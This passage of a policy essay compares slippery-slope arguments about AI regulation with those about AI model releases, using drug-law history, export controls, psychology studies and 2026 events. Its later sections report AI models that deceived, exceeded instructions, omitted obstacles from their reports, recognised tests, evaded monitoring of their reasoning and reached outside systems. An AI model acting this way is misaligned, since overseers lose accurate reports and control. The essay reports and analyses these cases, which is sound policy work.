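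The closed laboratories also had a commercial interest in restricting open models. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, the leading laboratories or their allies proposed a way to ban open models. Anthropic has denied in a statement that it wants such a ban, and one anonymous source isn't enough to establish the claim. If the source is right, some of the pressure for the feared ban came from companies that had wanted it all along and whose support didn't depend on an earlier rule.

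### What Washington did

The White House tried to distinguish the models from the companies. It defended open development and ordinary distillation but threatened sanctions over what it called covert, industrial-scale copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The same week, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's cyber abilities were significantly below those of other frontier models.

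In August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported some of the contents of the administration's secret review framework. It covers closed models that companies submit voluntarily, and explicitly places no restrictions on open models once developers have released them. The most important federal oversight scheme of the year thus left open models out, the opposite of what the podcast's chain predicts. Some experts immediately objected to the unequal treatment, complaining that it gave Chinese developers an advantage.

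On September 1 a House subcommittee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to support the use of American open models and identify barriers to it (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). The bill would also publicise the risks of Chinese open models (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Two weeks later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had threatened the sanctions in July, told Congress that the country needed more open-source models to compete with China (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026).

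In October, the Manhattan Institute proposed that the leading laboratories publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for a safe harbour from antitrust law. The laboratories had asked Congress for the safe harbour so that they could cooperate against security threats, including distillation. It would not protect anyone from lawsuits over harm caused by a published model, so the liability side of the calculation above would not change. But it would give laboratories a new reason to publish, because those that refused would lose a legal benefit they want.

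### Liability or national security?

Nearly all the reasons officials gave in 2026 for restricting open models concerned China: copying, dependence on a rival's technology, and the spread of cyberattack tools. The last concern applies to models from any country, and it grew more serious during the year. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

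Anyone who thought the chance of restrictions on open models was close to zero without a liability law should now raise that estimate. This weakens the slope claim, as the federal licence order weakened the first one, because the restrictions have other causes that refusing a liability rule would not remove. A heavy liability rule could still be harmful. The calculation suggests that strict liability could end much open release in a single step, and nothing that happened between 2023 and 2026 contradicts it.

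By early December the feared step had not been taken either. In November officials were still stopping short of restricting Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. They were considering a rule requiring American companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, which was meant to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing. Two days later the House committee published its findings under the comparison with Huawei. American carriers had bought Huawei's cheap equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committee's recommendations include building an American alternative and, under the heading "Know What Is Running," finding out where Chinese models are in use.

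A disclosure rule of this kind fits the slippery-slope argument much better than liability does. It is mild, and it resembles Volokh's example of gun registration. Banning Chinese models is difficult partly because nobody knows who has them, since companies can download them, rename them and build them into other products. A list of users would make a later ban easier, and many of the people proposing the list already want less use of the models. There has also been some movement. Security officials shelved an advisory about Chinese laboratories in 2025, but the House report cites a joint advisory that the National Security Agency and two other agencies issued in September 2026.

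The list could also slow the move toward a ban. If it showed that thousands of American companies depend on Chinese models, a ban would look expensive, and those companies would have a reason to fight it.

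## Evidence from other technologies and from experiments

The record on AI rules covers about three years, but a slide from disclosure to licensing could take decades. Older technologies have longer histories of regulation. US drug law moved from disclosure to licensing, while US limits on exporting fast computers and encryption loosened. Psychologists have tested parts of the slippery-slope process in experiments, and pollsters asked Americans about AI rules before any existed.

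### Drug law, 1906 to 1962

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 was largely a labelling law. Makers of medicines had to disclose on the label any alcohol, morphine, cocaine or certain other drugs, and the label could not misstate the ingredients, but nobody needed permission to sell a medicine.

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid version of a new antibacterial drug that used the poison diethylene glycol as a solvent. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. Federal officials could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir," which implied that the drug contained alcohol, and it did not.

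Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Before selling a new drug, a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that the drug was safe. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, the company could normally start selling it.

The next big step followed thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness and that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Since 1938, companies had been able to sell a new drug if the FDA did not object. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 required them to wait for the FDA's approval and to show that the drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments introduced full licensing 56 years after the labelling law.

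Anyone who opposed the 1906 act as a first step towards licensing would have been right about where the law was going. The earlier laws also helped bring licensing about, because they built up an agency of chemists and inspectors. The agency could take on new duties at lower cost, and it used its political power in the 1930s, when its staff campaigned for a stronger law with an exhibition of dangerous products that became known as the Chamber of Horrors. The 1938 law had just proved useful when Congress strengthened it in 1962. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had used it to keep thalidomide off the American market, and became a national hero. Congress went further than the disaster required, since thalidomide was unsafe and the main new requirement was proof that drugs worked.

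But it took disasters to get the votes. A bill to replace the 1906 act had been stalled in Congress since 1933 when the elixir killed its victims, and Senator Estes Kefauver's bill, which grew out of hearings on drug prices, was in trouble until the thalidomide story broke. Two other cases suggest that a disaster can produce licensing without a labelling law first:

- In 1901 thirteen children in St. Louis died after doctors gave them diphtheria antitoxin contaminated with tetanus. Congress required makers of vaccines and antitoxins to hold federal licences in 1902, four years before the labelling law.
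- Britain had no general requirement to show that a new medicine was safe before selling it. After thalidomide the government set up a review committee, and the industry promised not to market new drugs without its approval. The Medicines Act of 1968 made licences compulsory.

In the British case, a voluntary review became compulsory within a few years, which is a small slippery slope. However, ministers had planned this change, as they intended the committee to be a stopgap until they could legislate.

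In the United States, the labelling law and the 1938 act probably made licensing come sooner and shaped it, but Congress might well have adopted licensing without them.

Disclosure rules can also last. A 1994 US law requires labels on dietary supplements but doesn't require approval before sale. Congress passed it after manufacturers and their customers campaigned against the FDA's plans for stricter rules, and more than thirty years later it hasn't led to licensing.

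### Fast computers and encryption

For decades the United States has required licences to export fast computers to certain countries. In the 1990s it measured them by speed, in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. For civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India, the government raised the threshold five times in less than three years:

| Announced | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
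|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The last figure is 27 times the first. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, they became about 18 times faster over the same period, so the controls loosened even after accounting for faster computers.

The main pressure came from the market, as ordinary business computers kept reaching the export-control threshold and manufacturers lobbied to sell them. The administrative burden also pushed officials towards a lighter rule. Congress tightened the system once, in 1997, and this too was a response to an outside event, reports that Russian nuclear weapons laboratories had obtained American machines. It required exporters to notify the government of sales above 2,000 MTOPS to certain countries, and made the president wait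 six months before raising that figure.

a16z used the computer controls to show that fixed thresholds become outdated. They also bear on the firm's other fear, that officials who control a threshold will use it to widen their authority, and on that point they count against it. The licensing system itself survived, though. In October 2022 the Commerce Department set new performance thresholds for AI chips going to China, and it tightened them a year later. It was worried about China's military, and would have been without the old thresholds, but it already had the staff and legal powers to act. Because these controls required licences from the start, they can't show whether a reporting duty leads to licensing.

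Encryption software is a closer parallel to open models, since anyone can copy it. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only products with short, 40-bit keys. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a voluntary device that would encrypt phone calls while the government kept copies of the keys. Opponents feared, with good reason, that handing over keys would become compulsory. In 1997 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have required encryption products sold in the United States to give the authorities access, though it never became law.

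The government then loosened the export rules. At the end of 1996 it began to allow exports with 56-bit keys, at first only for companies that promised to develop a way for officials to recover the keys. From January 2000 companies could export most retail products with keys of any length after a one-time review, and people could publish source code online if they notified the government. The Diffusion Rule later exempted open weights on similar grounds.

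By then, American companies were losing sales to foreign rivals, and publishers of source code were challenging the controls in court under the First Amendment. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. The controls had also given software companies and privacy campaigners a common cause. The first step had therefore strengthened its opponents, which is the reverse of the political-power mechanism.

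### What these histories cannot show

One history of tightening and two of loosening are not enough to estimate how often modest rules lead to harsh ones. These cases were chosen because they resemble AI regulation or because people in the debate cite them, and nobody has counted all the disclosure laws that stayed as they were. When Volokh called for historical case studies in 2003, the candidates he listed, such as smoking bans and antidiscrimination law, had all grown over time. He separately suggested studying cases where a slippery slope seemed plausible but didn't occur.

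Whether an example shows a slippery slope can also depend on the end date chosen. One of his candidates is the federal income tax, whose top rate rose from 2% in the 1890s to 91% in the 1950s but has since fallen to 37%.

Nobody can observe how American drug law would have developed without the 1906 act. Britain is a useful but imperfect comparison, because British ministers could copy the American system. Warnings can also change the outcome they predict. Campaigners warned loudly that voluntary storage of encryption keys would become compulsory, and it didn't, perhaps because of their warnings. If so, the outcome doesn't show whether they were right about the risk.

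Documents can sometimes help show whether one step led to another. Volokh's *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes* (2005) gives an example from Massachusetts. In 1989 a Boston Globe editorial denied that a proposed ban on discrimination against gay people put the state on a slippery slope to gay marriage. When the state's highest court required recognition of same-sex marriage in 2003, it relied partly on that ban. A real slippery slope should leave this kind of evidence, although the court might have reached the same result without the ban. Volokh accepts that changing attitudes may have caused both steps. He also recalls a Tennessee court that refused to recognise an interracial marriage from another state, warning that incest and polygamy would follow. American law later accepted interracial marriage and still rejected the other two.

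### Extending a category

Experiments can provide a comparison that history lacks, because researchers can expose one group to the first step and not another. The psychologists Corner, Hahn and Oaksford did this in *The Slippery Slope Argument* (2006), where they presented 60 students at Cardiff University with an imaginary dispute about Finnish land.

The students learned that the government protected areas with an unusually high number of large animal species. It had refused protection to areas with 114 and 149 species and granted it to areas with 224 and 259. Half of the students then considered an area with 194 species, and the other half considered one with 218. Both groups had to judge whether the government would protect another area, with 179 species.

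In each half, 15 students learned that the government had protected the further area, then decided whether the one with 179 species qualified. When the newly protected area had 194 species, 11 of the 15 said yes, but when it had 218, none did. This is because 179 is closer to 194 than to 149, the highest number the government had refused, but closer to 149 than to 218.

The remaining 30 students rated a slippery-slope argument that protecting the further area would lead to protecting the one with 179 species. They found it more convincing when the further area had 194 species, giving it an average of 4 out of 10, compared with 2.6 otherwise. People therefore seem to have some sense of when a category is likely to expand.

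Corner's 2008 thesis, *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, reports two follow-ups. In one, 40 students judged whether the government should protect an area with 179 species, first after it had protected an area with 218 and again after it had also protected one with 194. A minority favoured protection the first time and half did the second time, and nobody switched the other way. In the other, 52 students considered which crimes should carry less than 20 years in prison. They were more convinced that leniency for assault with a knife would lead to leniency for assault with a gun (average rating 5.0) than that leniency for unarmed assault would (2.7).

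*The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (2011), by Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, reports that across three experiments, people were generally more likely to put the two ends of a slope in the same category, and found the argument stronger, when the ends were more similar. People's confidence in their classification also predicted how strong they found the argument.

This is good evidence that a first step can change later judgements, but the students had to guess where the line was. If the government had announced that it protected every area with more than 190 species, they would have learned nothing from another example. The experiments are therefore more relevant to a standard like "reasonable care" than to a compute threshold. They also concern which cases a rule covers, whereas licensing would change what the rule requires.

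Small steps don't always lead people further than large ones. *The road to bribery and corruption* (2017), by Köbis, Van Prooijen and colleagues, describes four experiments in which participants were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when they faced the choice abruptly than when they approached it gradually. The comparison with AI regulation is loose, because bribery is an individual moral choice, while a licensing bill needs a majority to pass.

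### Who finds slope arguments convincing

In their 2006 paper, Corner and colleagues also asked 60 students to rate slippery-slope arguments about four topics, including identity cards and euthanasia. The students found the arguments more persuasive when the feared outcome was more likely and when it was worse. Both factors should matter to someone weighing the risk of a slippery slope, so the students were not simply falling for a rhetorical trick.

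Newer work finds that people rely more on intuition when judging slippery-slope arguments. *And the next thing you know* (Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch, 2025) reports 15 studies with samples from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. In all four countries, conservatives rated slippery-slope arguments as more logical than liberals did, though the difference was modest. Most of the arguments were about everyday matters such as dieting and turning up late, so dislike of government alone doesn't explain the difference.

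One of these studies bears directly on how opponents of AI rules argue. In it, 500 Americans rated how logical arguments were, either with or without a middle step. In one version, a man who overspends by $5 today will overspend by $20 tomorrow and soon be broke, while the other version left out the $20. People rated the arguments as more logical with the middle step, and without it the gap between conservatives' and liberals' ratings disappeared.

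Opponents of SB 1047 mostly left out the middle steps, so they could probably have made their case more persuasive by supplying them. But a middle step doesn't make the outcome more probable. Going broke by way of the $20 can't be likelier than going broke by any route at all. A detailed story about how reporting becomes licensing may sound better than a vague one while describing only one of the possible paths. (Participants were rating logic here and not probability, so they weren't necessarily making a mistake.)

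Haigh, Wood and Stewart found in *Slippery slope arguments imply opposition to change* that people also infer a speaker's attitude from a slippery-slope argument. Someone who supports a reporting law and worries only about what it might lead to may therefore sound like an opponent of the law itself.

### Whether a law changes minds

Support for licensing could grow if people treat a reporting law as evidence that AI needs controlling. The best-known test of whether official decisions change attitudes like this is a study of the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling for same-sex marriage. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people five times in the months around the ruling. Afterward, people thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage and that support would keep growing, but their own opinions did not reliably change.

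Before the ruling, the same researchers ran an experiment with 1,673 people (Princeton University, *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms*, 2017). Some read that experts expected a favourable ruling, and others that experts expected an unfavourable one. Those who expected a favourable ruling saw more public support for gay marriage and were more supportive themselves (Association for Psychological Science, *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*). So personal attitudes shifted in the experiment but not after the actual ruling. The experiment had a proper comparison group, but the survey measured how people responded to the decision in ordinary life, along with everything else they heard about it.

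Other studies of same-sex marriage found some change in attitudes. Kreitzer, Hamilton and Tolbert interviewed the same Iowans before and after their state's supreme court legalised it, and concluded that some had changed their views under pressure from the new social norm. *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2015) compared surveys from before and after legalisation and found no large or lasting backlash. Researchers quoted by McGill University (2019) had evidence that legalisation reduced anti-gay bias, but warned that changing attitudes might also have led to the laws.

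An unpopular decision can have the opposite effect. In *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues studied the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. They interviewed people before a draft leaked, after the leak and after the final ruling, following one group throughout and drawing fresh samples as a check. Between the leak and the ruling, perceived public support for legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points in the group they followed and 2.0 in the fresh samples. The researchers think people were responding to heavy coverage of opposition to the ruling. People's own views on whether abortion should be legal barely changed, and Democrats' belief in the court's legitimacy fell by about 11 points over the whole period.

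The Dobbs case concerned Mississippi's 15-week limit on abortion, and after the ruling, people's average estimate of when a fetus can survive outside the womb fell from above 15 weeks to below it. People seem to have treated the legal limit as evidence about viability. If a compute threshold of 10^26 operations works the same way, people may think of models above it as dangerous and models below it as safe. This could strengthen support for stricter rules above the threshold, but it would also make the threshold harder to lower.

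None of these studies concerned AI. Few people have views on compute thresholds as settled as their views on marriage or abortion, so an AI law might change more minds. But the court rulings were widely publicized, and a reporting law is unlikely to change the views of people who don't know it exists. The effect on perceived norms may matter more than the effect on people's own views. A legislator who takes SB 53 as a sign that voters want AI regulation could become more willing to support licensing even if no voter has changed their mind.

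### Polls on AI rules

Americans told pollsters they wanted AI rules well before they had any. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 adults by the researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, 82% agreed that AI and robots need careful management, though the question was so vague that almost anyone could say yes. Monmouth University asked about something much closer to the feared step in January 2023, nine months before President Biden's reporting threshold. In that poll, 55% favoured a federal agency that would regulate AI similarly to the way the FDA approves drugs and medical devices.

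In a Pew Research Center survey in August 2024, when that threshold was the only one in force in the country, 58% of respondents were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% were more worried that it would go too far. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

These answers make it hard to argue that enacting AI regulation creates public demand for more of it. Much of the public already wanted more, and people who wanted an FDA for AI in January 2023 can't have got the idea from an order that Biden signed that October. A reporting law could still raise support further or make it firmer. To find out, pollsters would have to ask the same people the same questions before and after California's law took effect, both there and in a state without such a law.

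The polls create a different problem for defenders of modest rules. If a majority already leans towards licensing, public opinion does little to prevent it, and the obstacles have been the cost of setting it up, opposition from industry and the low priority most voters give the subject. A reporting law could reduce that cost without changing anyone's opinion. An accident could weaken all three obstacles at once, as the elixir and thalidomide disasters did for drug regulation.

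## The same test applied to AI deployment

People who want AI rules have their own slippery-slope argument, the *deployment slope*. They argue that each release of a more capable AI system makes the next, riskier release harder to refuse. In their account, a company releases a model with some worrying trait, nothing terrible happens, and people come to see the trait as normal. Customers build on the model, rivals respond with their own models, and the company judges its next model against the last one. Eventually it sells a model it would once have refused to release, although nobody decided to accept the danger.

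*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument at length. It takes the idea of normalized deviance from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had known for years that the seals in the booster rockets were eroding, but each safe flight made the erosion look more acceptable. By the night before the launch, engineers who wanted to postpone had to prove that flying was unsafe, when NASA should have had to prove it was safe.

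A company could more than double the risk of its models without anyone choosing to. Suppose it will release any model that is at most 10% riskier than its last one. After eight such releases, the risk can be about 2.14 times what it was at the start (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14).

Someone who thinks today's models are already too dangerous to release is making a first-step objection, which doesn't depend on what later models will be like.

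### What is the feared step?

"An AI catastrophe" is as vague as "government control of AI." It could mean narrowly that a company releases a model that fails a safety standard the company once held, or broadly that a release leads to mass deaths. The narrow version is much more likely, so an advocate can't use its probability as the probability of the broad one.

Even the narrow version is hard to check. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a Critical rating for cybersecurity. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the model was also rated High for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement (its ability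 to speed up AI research).

Within three months, a capability level that had been a reason for delay became a rating on a finished product. But the ratings describe what a model can do, and OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. A more capable model with better safeguards may be no riskier to release, so a careful version of the claim has to be about the remaining risk.

### Which mechanism leads there?

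Barkett and colleagues name four processes that preceded past disasters:

- **Production pressure:** competition makes caution expensive.
- **False assurance from prior success:** people treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety.
- **Structural secrecy:** in a large organisation, warnings don't reach the people who decide.
- **Erosion of independent oversight:** regulators come to trust the companies they regulate. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, the airliner that crashed twice in 2018 and 2019.

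All four could lead to a bad release, but production pressure and secrecy could do so on a company's first release. Only false assurance and weakening oversight explain how one release leads to another.

False assurance has some rational basis. Suppose you find it equally likely that models of a certain kind cause a disaster in 1% of releases or in 10%. After ten releases without a disaster, you should be about 72% confident that the lower figure is right. The mistake is to apply that result to a more capable model, which may be of a different kind.

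The same habit can develop among users. Willison (2025), a software developer, recommended an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. Willison wondered whether anyone would care about the weakness before it caused a loss that made headlines.

Releases also create a constituency, which is another example of the political-power mechanism. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within three years hundreds of millions of people were using it every week. When OpenAI replaced an older model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the old one for paying customers within days. These users made a release harder to reverse, but they were defending a model they already had against a more capable one, not demanding a riskier one. Investors are more likely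 to push for the next model, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026.

### Who must change their mind or gain power?

The best evidence that anyone changed their mind comes from Anthropic. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor, one executive explained to TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

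In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe an exception for competitors that had been growing since the start. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under the third, Anthropic no longer starts with strict future safeguards that it can relax if rivals don't match them, but with looser ones that it tightens if rivals adopt strict safeguards or if it has a clear lead. This resembles the series of exceptions that Rizzo and Whitman describe among judges, and it is better documentary evidence than opponents of SB 1047 had for their claims.

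Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is weaker evidence that releases caused the change. It acknowledges that the situation the company fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen," so Anthropic was acting on a prediction about its rivals. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) also gave other reasons: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, politics in Washington had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements.

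Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place. They had doubted the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they also think an unacceptably risky release is more likely without the promise, because breaking it would have damaged the company's reputation.

Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no conclusive evidence, and suggest a partial test. If companies are learning, their safety policies should change in response to new safety information, but if they are drifting, the changes should follow what competitors do. Anthropic's February revision fits both descriptions. OpenAI's overhaul that August looks more like learning, since it followed an incident and made controls stricter. After an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, the company restricted its research systems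 and paused its largest planned training run of a certain type, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Very few people have to change their minds, because under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and one designated officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether its plans can go ahead. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for proceeding depends heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose.

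The membership of the group that decides can also change, even if no one in it changes their mind. Jan Leike, who led work on controlling advanced AI at OpenAI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, both left in 2024 and publicly criticized the company. If the people most likely to object keep leaving, those who remain will approve more releases, just as Volokh's handgun ban passes once fewer voters own guns.

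### How likely is it without the earlier release?

This question counts against the slippery-slope argument about deployment for the same reason it counted against the licensing claim. If competition pushes companies towards riskier models, one company's restraint may change little.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of somebody releasing a dangerously flawed model within three years is 60% if a leading company releases its current model, 55% if it holds back but its rivals carry on, and 20% if every leading company holds back. The slippery slope then adds five percentage points to the risk of one company's release, but 40 to the risk of release by the whole industry. Someone arguing that one company should withhold its model can cite only the five-point increase.

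Some of the danger doesn't depend on releases. According to Fortune (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in the July break-in at Hugging Face, and the company took a week to find out about it. OpenAI could still have caused the incident if it had stopped selling new models but continued to train and test them.

Holding a model back might also make a later release more dangerous. If companies release small improvements often, users and officials can find problems while they are still manageable. After a long gap, they might face several years of progress at once. *AI as normal technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that AI has its effects as useful applications spread through the economy, and that this spread can only happen so fast. If so, institutions have more time to adapt than the pace of releases suggests. That is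 more reassuring about jobs than about cyberattacks, because an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out.

### What could stop the slide?

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence against the deployment slope. The company had planned to launch the model in October but confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

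OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. If every release made the next one nearly impossible to refuse, we would not expect this refusal. Market pressure was strong, but it didn't decide everything. The refusal came while the company was preparing to sell shares. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused other work in August, even though Anthropic was insisting that it didn't need to slow down.

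Refusal was easier in this case than it might be another time. OpenAI already had a new flagship on sale, so it could skip a model without leaving customers with an old product. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product as well as a safety risk. A refusal would be better evidence of restraint if the model worked perfectly for customers and endangered only other people.

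OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, fifty days after it shelved the earlier model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the new model's system card, the safety document OpenAI publishes with a model. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its own work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

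Either OpenAI fixed what was wrong in September, which would mean the safeguard worked, or it waited and then accepted something similar. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra on the tests the earlier model failed would show which happened. The system card's summary instead compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the last flagship OpenAI had released. That comparison is sensible for customers, but it can let standards drift, because a fault OpenAI accepted in September becomes the benchmark for November. Mowshowitz thinks even equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become less reliable as models learn to recognise them.

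OpenAI's earlier delays were also short. In the summer of 2025 it postponed its open-weight models indefinitely for more safety tests, then published them that August. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, 2026, less than four weeks after OpenAI announced that it was slowing the release. None of these delays shows that the company would hold back for a year while a rival sold a comparable model, though they don't prove that it can't stop. A short delay can still be valuable if the company uses it to fix something.

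Under its revised policy, Anthropic promises to delay in some circumstances. If it clearly leads in developing a model that could dramatically speed up research, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will match them before going ahead. But if two companies adopt these terms, are about equally advanced, and both have weak safeguards, neither promise requires either company to wait.

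### Laws and releases compared

| | A slide towards harsher AI rules | A slide towards riskier AI releases |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Legislators, governors, officials and judges | A company's chief executive and a few others, sometimes its board |
| How many must agree | Usually two legislative chambers and an executive, but one department can be enough for an order | A handful of people at any one company |
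| How visible each step is | Bills and votes are public, but agency guidance may attract little notice | Launches are public, but internal use and abandoned models may not be |
| Whether it can be reversed | Lawmakers can repeal a statute, though repeal may be harder than adoption | A company can switch off a closed model, but nobody can recall published weights |
| What stops the slide | Votes, vetoes, courts, elections and repeal | The company's own tests, customers who reject a bad product, lawsuits and government orders |

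Only one company has to be willing for a dangerous model to be released, whereas either chamber or the governor can usually stop a bill. This is a bigger difference between deployment and legislation than the number of people involved in each decision. If five developers each had a 90% chance of refusing to release a certain dangerous model, and decided independently, there would be only a 59% chance that all five would refuse. Their decisions aren't really independent, because one company's release gives the others a reason to follow.

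The comparison doesn't always favour regulation. In June 2026 a single department imposed a licence requirement by letter, without a vote. A chief executive can also stop a release in an afternoon, but a legislature may need years to repeal a law.

Abandoned models are harder to count than failed bills, which leave a public record. A company may drop a model without telling anyone, and OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Companies may have privately abandoned other models for safety reasons, so a list of public launches probably makes the deployment slope look steeper than it is.

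Releases differ most in whether a company can reverse them. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in June, but a company can't recall published weights. Sam Altman gave this as a reason for more testing when he postponed OpenAI's open models in 2025, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (*Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*, The Hans India).

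### Does a legislative model fit private companies?

Defenders of AI companies can object that the slope test comes from scholarship on legislatures and courts. A chief executive doesn't need a majority, isn't bound by precedent, and can approve one model and reject the next, as OpenAI did in September.

The objection is right about some of the mechanisms. The example of the 100 legislators has no close equivalent in a company where one person decides. Equal treatment matters less too, because no one can sue a company for releasing one model and refusing to release a similar one.

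But other mechanisms work without a vote. People inside a company can get used to small changes, treat past approvals as evidence of safety, and lose colleagues who would have objected. Barkett and colleagues draw their four processes from research on organisations, and cite a review of 33 studies that found this kind of drift in all five industries it covered, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. Volokh's definition requires only that one decision make *other people* more likely to take a later one, and those people can be a rival's executives or the company's own future managers.

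The organisational research has the same weakness as the history of drug regulation. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases can't show how often drift ends in failure. Many organisations may relax their standards for years and then tighten them without an accident, but these cases are rarely documented.

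### Applying one standard to both claims

An agency created to collect reports may plausibly want more power, and a company with a successful product may just as plausibly want to sell a more powerful one. If you accept the first slippery-slope argument because it sounds plausible, you have to accept the second too. Someone who doesn't trust officials to stop at collecting reports has no obvious reason to trust executives to stop before their models become unsafe.

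Anyone who asks for the mechanism behind a slippery-slope argument should supply one for their own. Supporters of SB 1047 could fairly ask who would turn a reporting duty into licensing, and why. When they warn about AI releases, they should say just as specifically who will approve the dangerous model and how earlier releases will have changed that person's decision. They also can't dismiss the Diffusion Rule as evidence of a slippery slope because it had other causes, then blame every risky launch on the one before it.

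Consistency requires asking the same questions of both arguments, but the answers can differ. Someone could reasonably conclude that competition makes a slide in deployment likely while vetoes make one in regulation unlikely, or that states abuse their powers more often than companies release dangerous products. The possible harms also differ. A bad licensing law could set innovation back years and concentrate power in government, and repealing it wouldn't recover the lost years. A model that helped someone start a pandemic could cause mass deaths, which no later decision could undo.

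Each slope can also slow movement down the other. Anthropic thinks the best way to achieve its recommended safeguards is probably to have outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers. Williams and Freund reply that a company which blames a collective problem for its weaker promises should push harder for regulation. OpenAI has also called for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. Unlike a single company's promise, a common rule would also bind the company's rivals. In the other direction, alarm over releases gave officials a reason to turn to licensing in 2026.

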